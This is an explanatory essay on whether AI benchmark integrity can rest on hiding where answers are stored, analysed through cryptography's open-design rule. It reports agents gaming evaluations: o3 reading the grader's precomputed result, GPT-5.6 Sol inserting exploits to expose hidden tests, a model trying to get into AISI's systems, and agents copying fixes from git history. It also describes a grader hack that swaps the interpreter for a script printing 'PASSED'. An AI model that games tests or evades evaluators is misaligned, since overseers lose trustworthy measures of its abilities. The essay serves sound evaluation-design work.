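# Should benchmark integrity depend on hiding where the answers are kept?

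## Benchmarks, answer keys and agents that look for them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Developers report benchmark scores when they release a model, companies use the scores to choose between products, and government institutes use them to judge what a system can do. Every benchmark needs a way to tell a right response from a wrong one, so someone has usually stored the right answer or the material from which it follows. This is called the ground truth.

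Where the answers were stored hardly mattered when a model only read a question and wrote a reply, because the model could not open the file on the evaluator's machine that held them. Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are language models that act over many steps with tools such as a search engine, a browser or a command line. Agents can open files, and benchmark answers are often stored in a file.

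### How a run works

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines the usual terms. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it is a trial. A program called the harness prepares the environment, gives the agent its instructions and tools, records every step and passes the result on for grading. The grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, scores the result. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the grader can check whether the reservation exists in the database instead of relying on the report. The agent normally works in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what it can reach. This is often a container, which packages a copy of an operating system with the task's files.

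The parts of a benchmark are clearest in coding benchmarks such as SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of software tasks drawn from real projects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of that benchmark, lists five parts for each task: an instruction, a container with the code as it stood before the change, a reference patch (the change that human programmers made), hidden tests, and a program that runs the tests and reads the result. The patch and the tests both count as ground truth. The patch is the answer, and the tests reveal much of it because they contain the values a correct program must return.

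### Where the ground truth can sit

Benchmark designers have roughly five options, and some tasks use several at once.

- A public dataset. The authors publish questions and answers together so that others can rerun the benchmark and check it. Anyone can download them, including an agent with a browser.
- The task's own files. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark that runs agents on virtual machines, keeps the ground truth in a folder named "reference", which the agent is not supposed to see and which only the scoring step uses. The format described in Harbor's *Task Structure*, the documentation of a framework for running agents in containers, has one folder for tests and an optional one for a worked solution.
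- The grader's memory. Some graders calculate the right answer during scoring. No file holds it, but the value exists for as long as the program runs.
- A private server. The agent or its developer sends in a submission, and a machine elsewhere grades it and returns a score.
- Nowhere. A program that checks a mathematical proof line by line needs no model proof for comparison, and the flight-booking task needs only a look at the database.

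### One task, followed through a run

Suppose a small open-source library called Tidewater predicts high tides, but its times are an hour late on the day the clocks go back. For one harbour on 27 October 2024, it returns 07:12 instead of 06:12. A user reports the bug. A maintainer changes four lines to fix it and adds a test that checks for 06:12. Two years later, a benchmark author turns the episode into a task. The agent gets the code from before the fix, with the user's report as its instruction, and its score depends on whether its code passes the maintainer's test.

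The answer is available before the run starts. The four lines are on GitHub, where the project keeps its code, and in the library's newest release. If the benchmark is public, they are also in its dataset. A model trained on any of these sources may already have learned the fix.

Next the author builds the container and can include the answer without noticing. A project's git history records every change to its code, so if the author copies the whole history, the later fix comes with it. Dan and colleagues note that this happened first in SWE-bench, the benchmark on which SWE-Bench Pro was modelled, and then in SWE-Bench Pro itself. Stray files can also contain answers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran agents on a set of hacking puzzles called Cybench. It later discovered that agents had found a solution in a configuration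 file, where someone had left it by accident.

While working, an agent can read anything in its container and, if the network is open, anything on the internet. For Tidewater, it could fetch the current code from GitHub, or install the latest release and read the repaired function there. CAISI recorded OpenAI's o3 model using both methods on SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of SWE-bench. CAISI had left the network open because the agents needed it to install software that the tasks required. Anthropic also saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by examining the git history left by earlier trials.

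When the tests are added also matters. Task writers for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, are told to keep tests out of the container image, and the harness copies them in only after the agent has finished. The expected value, 06:12, is therefore absent while the agent works. But to grade the repair, the harness has to run the agent's code, and at that moment the code and the expected value may be in the same running program. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report from an independent evaluator, describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast routine for a graphics processor, whose output the grader would compare with a known correct result. o3 submitted code that traced back through the chain of function calls, found the result the grader had already calculated, and returned it. A "repaired" tide function could do the same without handling the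 clock change.

Moving the tests to another machine closes some of these openings. Others remain if the agent can submit several times and see some response, because a submitted program can include code that reports on its surroundings. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model put exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

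An agent can also attack the scoring instead of looking for the answer. The original SWE-Bench Pro ran its grader in the same sandbox the agent had used. Dan and colleagues showed that a scripted agent could get full marks without touching the source code, by replacing the Python interpreter with a script that printed "PASSED". CAISI calls this grader gaming and treats it separately from reading a solution. It is one reason a benchmark that stores no answers is not automatically safe. On CVE-Bench, a set of tasks about known security flaws, the grader checks the target server for an effect, such as the server becoming unresponsive. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-4o was supposed to trigger a particular flaw but flooded the server with random data instead.

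### Benchmark integrity and the two kinds of contamination

A benchmark has integrity when an agent can earn a high score only by using the ability that the benchmark claims to measure. This is a stronger condition than correct grading. Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. The maintainer's four lines satisfy the Tidewater instruction, so a grader is right to pass them even if the agent copied them, but the pass then doesn't show whether the agent could have found the error on its own.

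CAISI's account of cheating has the same focus. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define it as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator has implemented it, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". An agent can do this without breaking an explicit rule, and without any awareness of doing wrong. As NIST's *Background* to the same work explains, what counts for validity is the evaluator's intent and not the model's. (NIST is the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs.)

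Exposure to a test's questions or answers is called contamination, and it can happen at two different times, one of which is training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's tasks. All three could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Given a snippet of one task's description, GPT-5.2 produced the fix. Even a partial memory can help. In another task, the hidden tests required a parameter that the instruction did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

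Contamination can also happen during the test itself. CAISI uses the term solution contamination for cases in which an agent solves a task by "accessing information that goes beyond what was intended" and beyond what it would have in the realistic setting that the evaluation imitates. The comparison with a realistic setting matters because programmers search the web all day, so searching is not in itself a fault. But a programmer who meets a new bug cannot look up next month's fix, while an agent tested on the same bug later may be able to. CAISI also points out that solution contamination can affect a benchmark newer than the model, which the model cannot have memorised.

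How much this inflates scores depends heavily on the model and the set-up. In the logs that CAISI reviewed in 2025, solution contamination accounted for at least 0.3% of the Cybench runs and 0.1% of those on SWE-bench Verified. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a 2026 study from the coding-tool company Cursor, used a model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro. It found that in 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the known fix rather than worked it out. When Cursor removed the git history and restricted network access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The two studies used different models, tasks and prompts, so the gap between their results is not a reliable measure of a trend.

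In Jain's results, the agent's score fell by much less than the share of copied fixes would suggest, so the agent could evidently solve many of the tasks whose answers it had looked up. Dan and colleagues report a similar result. A leading model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved, and it still solved 237 of them once GitHub was blocked. A copied answer is therefore weak evidence that the agent lacked the ability to solve the task, but the original score could not distinguish those 237 tasks from the other 114.

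### Who might obtain the answers

An agent may find the answers by accident, for example when it installs a package the task needs and the package contains the fix. In a case Jain describes, the task concerned an old bug in jq, a tool for processing data. The agent began innocently, by trying to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq already on the machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

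Other agents search for answers from the start, or keep trying when ordinary methods fail. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it examined attempted to cheat. Attempts included searching the web for solutions and probing the evaluation software for leaks. One model faced a task that was impossible because of a configuration error. It wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The way cheating attempts are scored can greatly change a model's results. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure robust.

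Finally, a developer who wants a better score may exploit a loophole. The Terminal-Bench team calls this "cheating" and uses "reward hacking" for cases where a model finds the loophole itself. It removed one company, OpenBlock, from its leaderboard for storing encrypted solutions in its agent's program file. It removed another, QuantFlow, because its agent came with the tests folder of every task, which the company said was an accident. It is not always clear whether the agent or the developer is responsible. ForgeCode's agent starts each task by writing a file of notes, and in several cases it downloaded the solution into those notes. Terminal-Bench set the scores for these trials to zero but did not list a removal.

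A defence that works against one of these parties may do nothing about another. Deleting leftover files, or putting the tests in a folder that no task mentions, protects against accidents but offers little protection against an agent that lists every file on the machine. Written rules have a similar limit. When METR added an instruction not to cheat to one of its 2025 tasks, o3 still cheated in a majority of runs. Cutting the network stops an agent from fetching the Tidewater fix, but has no effect on a developer who has packed the fix into the agent beforehand, or on a model that memorised it in training. Keeping the tests private makes things harder for the developer, but the agent can still read them if the harness copies them into the sandbox while the agent is running. The threat of removal from a leaderboard works on companies because they have a reputation to lose.

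### The question

A model has situational awareness if it knows that it is a model and can recognise whether it is currently in testing or in deployment. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from earlier work. Evaluation awareness is the part of situational awareness that lets a model tell that it is being tested, and sometimes which test it is taking.

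The Tidewater task's author could set the file permissions so that the operating system refuses to open the maintainer's test for the agent, even if the agent knows where it is. Or the author could leave the test readable in an unlikely folder and not mention it, which protects the test only until the agent looks there. An agent that recognises the benchmark may also know where such benchmarks keep their files. Protection that depends on the other side's ignorance in this way is called obscurity. Can an evaluator trust a score if the agent could have read the answers and just didn't know where to look?

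## Obscurity and the open-design rule in cryptography

Armies faced a version of this question long before computers. An enemy might intercept a commander's orders or capture the method used to send them, and the commander had to decide which of these losses the system could survive. Cryptographers eventually settled on the rule that a system should stay secure even if the other side knows everything about it except the key, which is a small secret, such as a random number, that users can change when they need to. This rule is called Kerckhoffs's principle, or the open-design rule.

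### From codebooks to computers

Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for an army's cipher in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). Under the second, which became the open-design rule, the system must "not demand secrecy" and may "without inconvenience fall into enemy hands", in the English translation that Gantmann and Akhawe reproduce in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*.

Kerckhoffs objected to secrecy in the material parts of a system, meaning its tables, codebooks and machines, but not to secrecy of the key. Everyone who used the system needed a copy of these parts, so every battle put a copy at risk, and in practice only commanders-in-chief could use it. One of his examples of such a loss came from Napoleon's war in Spain, when a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French general Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake two towns. Kerckhoffs wanted the army to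 replace its codebook with a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy if they liked.

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, turned the rule into a mathematical assumption in 1949. His paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* supposes that "the enemy knows the system being used". He expected readers to call this unrealistic, since a codebreaker often doesn't know what kind of cipher he is facing. He replied that the codebreaker's uncertainty about the design can count as part of the key, and that the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because the users of any system must expect the enemy to discover it eventually.

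Saltzer and Schroeder applied the rule to shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under their principle of open design, protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, rather than on the ignorance of potential attackers. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical users can check that it is adequate. They added that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. A public benchmark is also widely distributed, since anyone reproducing a score needs its containers, its harness and usually its grader.

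### Why a key can stay secret when a design cannot

A key and a program are both strings of bits, but a key is much easier to hide. In *Gaming security by obscurity*, Pavlovic (2011) argues that this is because encrypted data only has to be unreadable without the key, while a disguised program also has to run. Anyone with a copy of the program can watch what it does and work backwards. In practice, reverse engineering an algorithm is usually much easier than finding the right key.

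A good key is also hard to guess because someone chose it at random from an enormous number of possibilities. Shannon pointed out that a cipher's secrecy comes only from the other keys that could have been chosen, so a system with a single possible key has no secrecy. People choose designs from a fairly small stock of ideas that their opponents also know, rather than at random.

A leaked key is also easier to replace than a leaked design, because users can pick another key, while replacing a secret design takes new equipment, new training and a new idea. Kerckhoffs's third requirement was that correspondents be able to change the key at will, and Gantmann and Akhawe observe that people often forget this requirement when they quote the second. If users couldn't change the key, keeping it secret would be just as fragile as keeping the design secret.

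Kerckhoffs called the ability to change keys essential but deceptive, because an army could not count on managing it through a long campaign. Some officers argued that a weak cipher was good enough, since most orders matter for only three or four hours. He replied that an enemy who solves one message can immediately read every other message in the same key. His point applies even more strongly to benchmarks. A benchmark may use the same ground truth for years, so a developer who finds the answers once has them for every later run.

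### Is a stored answer a key?

In Shannon's scheme, a benchmark's answers correspond to the message, and the key is whatever protects that message. An evaluator could object that hiding the answers follows the rule, because everything about the benchmark is public except the answer key. The objection sounds right because the answers are commonly called a key, but it mistakes the message for the key.

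A benchmark answer makes a poor cryptographic key. The expected value in the Tidewater task is 06:12, and a day has only 1,440 minutes, so even a blind guess has a fair chance by the standards of cryptography. An agent can also calculate the value by subtracting the reported hour from the program's 07:12. The author can't replace 06:12 with a random value, because the tide determines it, and would instead have to find another bug, then write and check another task. If the value leaks, it damages every later score on that task.

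The objection is right that an evaluator may keep ground truth secret. Open design allows a bank to keep the contents of its vault secret, but the vault must still hold against a thief who has the plans. Likewise, a benchmark's safeguards must keep the answers from an agent that has read all the documentation.

### Content, location and access

An evaluator can keep an answer from an agent in three ways, which people often run together under the word "hidden".

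| Protection | In the Tidewater task | If the agent learns the full layout |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of content | The test file is encrypted, and the key is on another machine | The agent can find the file but can't read it |
| Secrecy of location | The test file is readable, in an unlikely folder | The agent reads the answer |
| Control of access | The operating system refuses to open the file, or the file is on a machine the agent can't reach | The agent knows where the answer is and still can't get it, unless the control has a flaw |

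Only the protection in the middle row depends on the agent not knowing the design. Shannon left this kind of protection out of his theory. He classed invisible ink and messages hidden in innocent text as "concealment systems", which he considered mainly a psychological problem. Their strength depends on what the searcher happens to think of, which is hard to calculate even when the searcher is human.

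Saltzer and Schroeder discuss access control at length. They picture a wall around each piece of information, with one door and a guard who demands proof of permission. Their glossary defines a "protected object" as one whose existence is known but whose internals can be reached only through an approved program. Two of their other principles describe the guard's job. Under complete mediation, the guard checks every request for every object. Under fail-safe defaults, the guard refuses unless someone has granted permission, so a forgotten file starts out closed. A benchmark that leaves its files readable and relies on the agent not to look grants access by default.

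Saltzer and Schroeder also describe computer systems that could not stop a determined user from reading any stored information, though many had features to prevent mistakes. Such features are useful because someone who gets past them has probably done so on purpose, but Saltzer and Schroeder thought it wrong to claim that these systems provided any security. An instruction telling the agent to stay out of the reference folder is the same kind of feature.

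A location can sometimes act as a key. If an evaluator stores the answers at a web address containing a long random string, and nobody can list the addresses on that server, the address works as a password and must be guarded as carefully as one. The grader needs the address, and if the grader's settings are in the agent's container, the agent can read it there.

### Six bits against 128

Shannon measured the size of a key as the logarithm of the number of possible keys, and the same measure works for hiding places. In base two, the unit is the bit, and each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities.

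Suppose an agent knows that the answers are on one of 64 plausible hosts, such as code repositories, dataset sites and file servers, and considers each equally likely. Its uncertainty is

log₂ 64 = 6 bits.

If it tries the hosts in random order, it needs about 32 attempts on average and at most 64. At one attempt per second, the search ends within about a minute.

Modern keys are commonly 128 bits long, which allows 2¹²⁸ possibilities, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. By comparison, Saltzer and Schroeder calculated that a four-letter password has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities, which is about 19 bits. That might be adequate against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second would try them all in under half a second. The same computer would need about 5 × 10²⁴ years, on average, to find a 128-bit key.

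A choice among 64 hosts gives at most six bits of uncertainty, and usually less, because the hosts are rarely equally likely. If the agent thinks there is an even chance that the answers are on GitHub and divides the remaining probability evenly among the other 63 hosts, its uncertainty falls to about four bits. It can then expect to find the answers on its first attempt half the time by trying GitHub.

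Clues can make a search practical even when there are far more possibilities. A cipher that swaps each letter for another has 26! possible keys, which is about 88 bits. Yet Shannon calculated that roughly 30 letters of intercepted English are enough to determine the solution, and Kerckhoffs showed how to begin by finding the symbol that stands for E. An agent looking for answers also has clues that are not reflected in the count of hosts, including the name of the benchmark, the folder names in its documentation, and the import lines in the grader's code.

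Shannon's first reply gives a way to combine the two kinds of protection. If an attacker needs both a 128-bit key and the location, the location adds at most six bits, for a total of at most 134. Hiding the location therefore adds very little to a system that already has a proper key, and provides at most six bits of protection to a system without one.

### What the defenders of obscurity get right

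For most of its history, the open-design rule rested on experience more than proof, and several writers have questioned how widely it applies. One long-running debate is whether openness helps attackers more than defenders. Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, showed that under some standard assumptions openness helps both equally.

His proof treats security flaws as ordinary bugs. It assumes that the chance of bug *i* surviving *t* random tests is e^(−Eᵢt), where Eᵢ measures how easy the bug is to trigger. With many bugs and long testing, the chance of a failure on the next test is roughly K/t, where K depends on the code's initial quality. If closing the source makes every bug λ times harder to find, an attacker has to work λ times as hard for each one. But the testers also achieved only 1/λ as much before release, so they left more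 bugs behind. The two effects cancel, and the failure rate is still K/t.

The theorem assumes many independent bugs that people discover at random and fix at once, and Anderson presented it as a guide to what matters when those conditions fail. His example of a failure is the cryptographic processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs. For about 20 years, few people outside the payment industry took any interest in them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Loopholes in a benchmark's harness or grader may fit the theorem reasonably well, since publishing the code helps both cheats and auditors, but exposed answers don't, because moving the file afterwards does not remove the answers from a model already trained on them.

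Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, reach a result less favorable to secrecy by modeling hackers who choose which system to examine. Good hackers report the flaws they find, while bad hackers exploit them and usually gain more. Examining a closed system takes effort that examining an open one doesn't. Bad hackers expect larger rewards, so they are more willing to make that effort, and they make up a larger share of the people studying closed systems. Park and Park prove that when there are enough hackers, a bad hacker is more likely to be the first to find the flaws in a closed system than in an open one.

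The result depends on at least some good hackers being able to examine open systems for free, and it may not hold if everyone pays even a small cost. For benchmarks, it describes developers and auditors better than agents, because an agent under test doesn't choose which benchmark it enters. A company that wants a higher leaderboard position has more reason to study a closed harness than an unpaid reviewer does.

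Secrecy is easier to justify when the attacker gets only one try. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) considers separately how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Publishing a cipher may help defenders a great deal because experts can then improve it, whereas publishing the position of a minefield mostly helps the enemy. Swire argues that hidden defences work best against a first attack and much less well when attackers can probe easily and repeatedly, learning each time. His model has a separate variable for how much an attacker learns from each attack (Shostack + Friends Blog, *Swire on Disclosure*, 2004).

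This led to an exchange on a security mailing list, where Aitel (2004), in *Re: Security & Obscurity*, answered Swire. Swire had been responding to the objection that an attacker can run a program as many times as the attack requires. He argued that the objection fails when the program is on someone else's system and the attacker has no continuous access to it. Both situations occur in benchmarks. An agent in its own container can list every folder with one command and try again if that fails. An agent that can send only three submissions to a private server, and gets back only a score, can learn far less. A fresh copy of a model also starts each run with no memory of the last one, which favours the evaluator until a developer trains on the logs or someone posts the answers' location online.

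Modern cryptography assumes that attackers have limited computing power. Pavlovic defends obscurity by asking why it should not also assume that they have limited ability to devise attacks. A child-proof lock, for example, usually has no key and works because a toddler can't figure out the mechanism. He proposes measuring the work needed to derive an attack from a description of the system.

Pavlovic's other example closely resembles a benchmark with its answers in the container. The film on a DVD is encrypted to prevent copying, but the disc has to include the key for players to show the film, so the designers hid it there. BrowseComp, a web-browsing benchmark, likewise publishes encrypted answers along with the means to decrypt them. Pavlovic accepts that hiding the DVD key does not stop a sophisticated attacker, but says it works because most users are not sophisticated. An evaluator can't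 rely on that reasoning for long, because the agents worth testing are the most capable ones, and o3 has already traced through a running grader to the expected result.

An evaluator can still use obscurity as an extra protection. NIST advises server administrators that security should not *depend* on keeping the implementation secret, which leaves them free to keep it secret anyway. The US Department of Homeland Security has supported work on moving-target defence, in which a system keeps changing its configuration so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. Saltzer and Schroeder list ignorance, alongside contracts and barbed wire, among the outside measures that can provide part of a system's protection, and they describe their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Putting the Tidewater test in an unlisted folder is therefore harmless if the operating system also blocks access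 to it, but it would be a mistake to trust the score because the folder is unlisted.

### Where the analogy strains

Shannon's diagram of a secrecy system places the enemy outside, listening to the line between sender and receiver, whereas a benchmark evaluator lets the possible adversary in, gives it tools and wants it to try as hard as it can. The DVD designers had a similar problem, since they were protecting films from the people who had bought them. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program should have only the access its job requires, but the job in a benchmark may require a command line and the open web. Removing them can change what the test measures.

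A weak defence also has a different effect in a benchmark, because the adversary is the model being measured. A cipher that clever codebreakers can break has failed, but hidden answers that only clever agents can find raise some scores and not others. The evaluator can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, because the gain is uneven and may be largest for the models that are best at searching.

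A larger difference is that an agent is supposed to work out a benchmark's secret answers from the questions, whereas in cryptography any method of recovering the message without the key is a break. Shannon's ideal of perfect secrecy therefore can't apply to benchmarks. A cipher has perfect secrecy if intercepting the coded text leaves the enemy's probabilities for every possible message unchanged. A question with that property would give the agent no information about its answer, so the agent could only guess.

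A correct answer is therefore not a sign of a break-in. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss "compromise recording", in which a system makes up for weak protection by reliably showing that someone has got through. Their example is a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get in only by damaging the cabinet. Reading a file damages nothing, and a copied answer of 06:12 looks the same as a calculated one. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs a record of what the agent did.

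Finally, cryptographers can change their keys without losing anything they care about, but an evaluator who replaces the questions after every leak can no longer directly compare this year's scores with last year's. Secrecy also makes it harder to check that the answers are right. Reviewers can examine a cipher thoroughly without seeing anyone's real key. But if the Tidewater maintainer had typed 06:21 by mistake, a correct repair would fail the test, and an outsider who couldn't read the test couldn't easily find out why.

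## The case against hidden locations, premise by premise

Cryptographers distrust hidden designs because opponents have so often uncovered them. Whether agents uncover hidden answers is a separate question, and evaluators now have experiments and logs that bear on it. If the Tidewater test is readable in an unlisted folder, the case against trusting the score has five premises:

1. The agent can tell that it is being tested, and by which benchmark.
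2. It can find the place that holds the answers.
3. Only its ignorance of that place keeps the answers from it.
4. It will use an answer that it finds.
5. The score will count that answer as a success.

If all five premises hold in a run, a pass may show only that the agent found the folder containing the answers. The score can mislead even if they don't hold in every run, and how far it misleads depends on how often all five hold in the same run.

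### Recognising a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve models could tell if a transcript of a conversation or agent run came from a test or from real use. Of the transcripts, 413 came from benchmarks and 333 from real use, such as coding sessions that users had published. Each model answered up to five either-or questions about a transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

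The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The judges ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. The newest of the twelve judges dates from March 2026, so current models can probably do better.

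Some benchmarks are much easier to recognise than others. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro classed every BrowseComp transcript as a test, whichever question they were asked. SWE-bench tasks look more like ordinary work. GPT-5.4 almost always chose a benchmark when asked where these tasks came from, but almost never chose measurement when asked whether the motive was to get something done or to measure performance.

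The judges' explanations show some of the cues they relied on. One office task, a profit-and-loss spreadsheet, included a line saying that someone would grade the final message. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the line as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 classed the task as real on the grounds that real workflows include review criteria too. Writing style also affected the verdicts, as every judge was more likely to accept a transcript as real use if Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies, whatever the user had asked for.

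Li and colleagues put the question to the models directly, so they treat their figures as an upper bound on what models notice. (The figures would be too low if models hid what they noticed, which nobody has tested.) Evidence from models that weren't asked is less complete. In results that Li and colleagues collect, Apollo Research, an AI safety group, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming. Anthropic found that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The absence of these remarks is weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed a test, since models that write out no reasoning make them less than 1% of the time.

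*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from real ones. The probe did so with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models studied. This shows that the models contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but not that they use it.

Noticing a test does seem to be different from acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that in eight experiments on 37 open models, detecting a test, changing behaviour because of it, and researchers' ability to control the effect often did not occur together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models say they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do. It also cites an outside evaluator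 that was concerned enough about test recognition to withhold its assessment of a model's alignment.

Most of this work is about whether models behave better when they think someone is watching. An agent looking for answers gains more from knowing *which* test it is taking than from knowing it is being watched, because it can then search for the test by name. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses a classification in which one way a model can recognize a test is by recalling a known benchmark, such as SWE-bench, from training data.

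The clearest examples come from Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, a system for training and testing agents that do research on the web. They reprint excerpts from runs in which agents looked for benchmark answers. One agent guessed that its question came from a benchmark called DeepHalluBench, reasoned that the benchmark might include ground-truth answers, and set out to find its data file. Nobody had prompted it to consider whether this was a test. Because Pang and colleagues chose these excerpts as illustrations, the excerpts can't show how often agents identify a benchmark by name.

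### An agent doesn't have to know

The argument holds even if agents don't recognise the benchmark. An agent searches the web for the most distinctive phrases in a hard question, as a person would. If someone has posted the benchmark online, the best match for those phrases may be the question itself, with the answer beside it.

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named and measured this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They define search-time contamination as a search returning clues from the evaluation set itself that point to an answer. Their measurements don't depend on what the agent believed about its situation, and they left the effect of situational awareness to later work.

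So the other four premises still lead to the same conclusion without the first. Recognizing the test only makes the search faster and more deliberate. Disguising a test as ordinary work therefore won't protect answers that an ordinary search can find.

### Where agents find the answers

Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI ran three Perplexity search agents on three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-written questions in over a hundred fields), SimpleQA (short factual questions), and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They logged every source the agents retrieved and flagged a question if one of the sources retrieved for it was a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. They flagged about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% of those in SimpleQA, and between 1.9% and 4.2% of those in GPQA.

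The result depended on the agents' tools. Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. They suspect that those companies' search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. If so, a limitation in the tools protected the benchmark, and an update could remove that protection without the benchmark's creators knowing.

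Hugging Face is only one place to look. The agents that Pang and colleagues studied also found answers in

- logs that other researchers had published from earlier evaluations, including the answer a previous agent had given;
- another agent's complete record of its search, with its intermediate queries and evidence;
- research papers that used a benchmark question as a worked example and printed the ground truth;
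- a complaint on GitHub that one of BrowseComp's answers was misspelled, which gave the correct spelling.

None of these people meant to help a future test-taker, and the complaint was useful to the benchmark. But each post added a copy that the benchmark's authors couldn't hide, and extra copies shorten a search. If *k* of the 64 equally likely hosts in the earlier example hold a copy, an agent that tries hosts in random order needs (64 + 1)/(*k* + 1) attempts on average to find one. That is about 32 attempts with one copy and about 11 with five.

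In coding benchmarks, the answer is often on the machine. The Chinese laboratory IQuestLab first announced a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified for its model IQuest-Coder-V1. *IQuest-Coder-V1*, an independent technical review, recounts that the laboratory had used outdated container images that let the model see later changes in the project's git history. Outside researchers found that the model had copied the answer from that history in 24.4% of its runs. IQuestLab reran the test in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%.

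Members of the SWE-bench team have explained that they had code to remove the history and believed the code was sufficient. They added that the fault took time to surface partly because only more recent models seemed to be affected. The answers had been readable all along, and the benchmark was safe from this fault only while models didn't look at the history.

### What else protects them

The third premise, that only ignorance protects the answers, is a claim about the evaluator's set-up more than about the agent, and in some benchmarks it is false. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the research group runs the benchmark without giving the agent network access and deletes all git history later than the bug report. Under these conditions, an agent could know exactly where the fix is on GitHub and still be unable to fetch it.

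Other benchmarks have safeguards that add little protection beyond hiding where the answers are. OpenAI's BrowseComp encrypts its answers, but the key is public so that anyone who reruns the benchmark can grade the results. The encryption still prevents a search for the text of an answer from turning up the file, and it keeps the plain answers out of the training data if a model is trained on the file. But it can't stop an agent that can run code and has found the file and the key. Han and colleagues warned in 2025 that more capable agents might get past simple encryption of this kind.

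*WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the same weakness in a purer form. It describes a system that automatically builds small websites for testing browser agents. In one task, the agent must book a wedding venue for 80 guests. A calendar shows which dates are affordable and a chart shows when the white roses bloom, and only one Saturday, 16 May 2026, satisfies both. The venue costs $3,200 and catering costs $90 a head, so the total with a 10% service fee is $11,440. A correct booking produces a confirmation code, which the agent reports along with the total.

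The website runs entirely in the browser, without a server, so the correct code has to be sent with the page. Yuan and colleagues store the code in a data file in Base64 and call this encryption. Base64 is a standard way of writing data in a limited set of characters. It has no key and programmers routinely decode it, so by Shannon's measure it provides zero bits of protection against anyone who knows the format.

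The file also contains decoy codes, which are in the right format but wrong. An agent receives one if it books a Friday, orders the wrong catering or enters the wrong number of guests. Decoys are a good way to catch careless work and show the evaluator which mistake the agent made. They don't help against an agent that reads the file, because labels in the file distinguish the correct code from the decoys.

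In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, the agents worked from screenshots and the page's structure, and could take at most 50 browser actions. Those limits may have been what kept the agents from reaching the data file. An evaluator who ran the same tasks with an agent that also had a command line would lose that protection and might not notice.

Hugging Face offers a form of access control called gating, which requires users to get permission before they download a dataset. The publishers of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA both used it. It failed because people who had permission uploaded ungated copies. Han and colleagues found that some had also removed the string that marks the data as off-limits for training. The answers to these two benchmarks were therefore again safe only from agents that hadn't come across an ungated copy.

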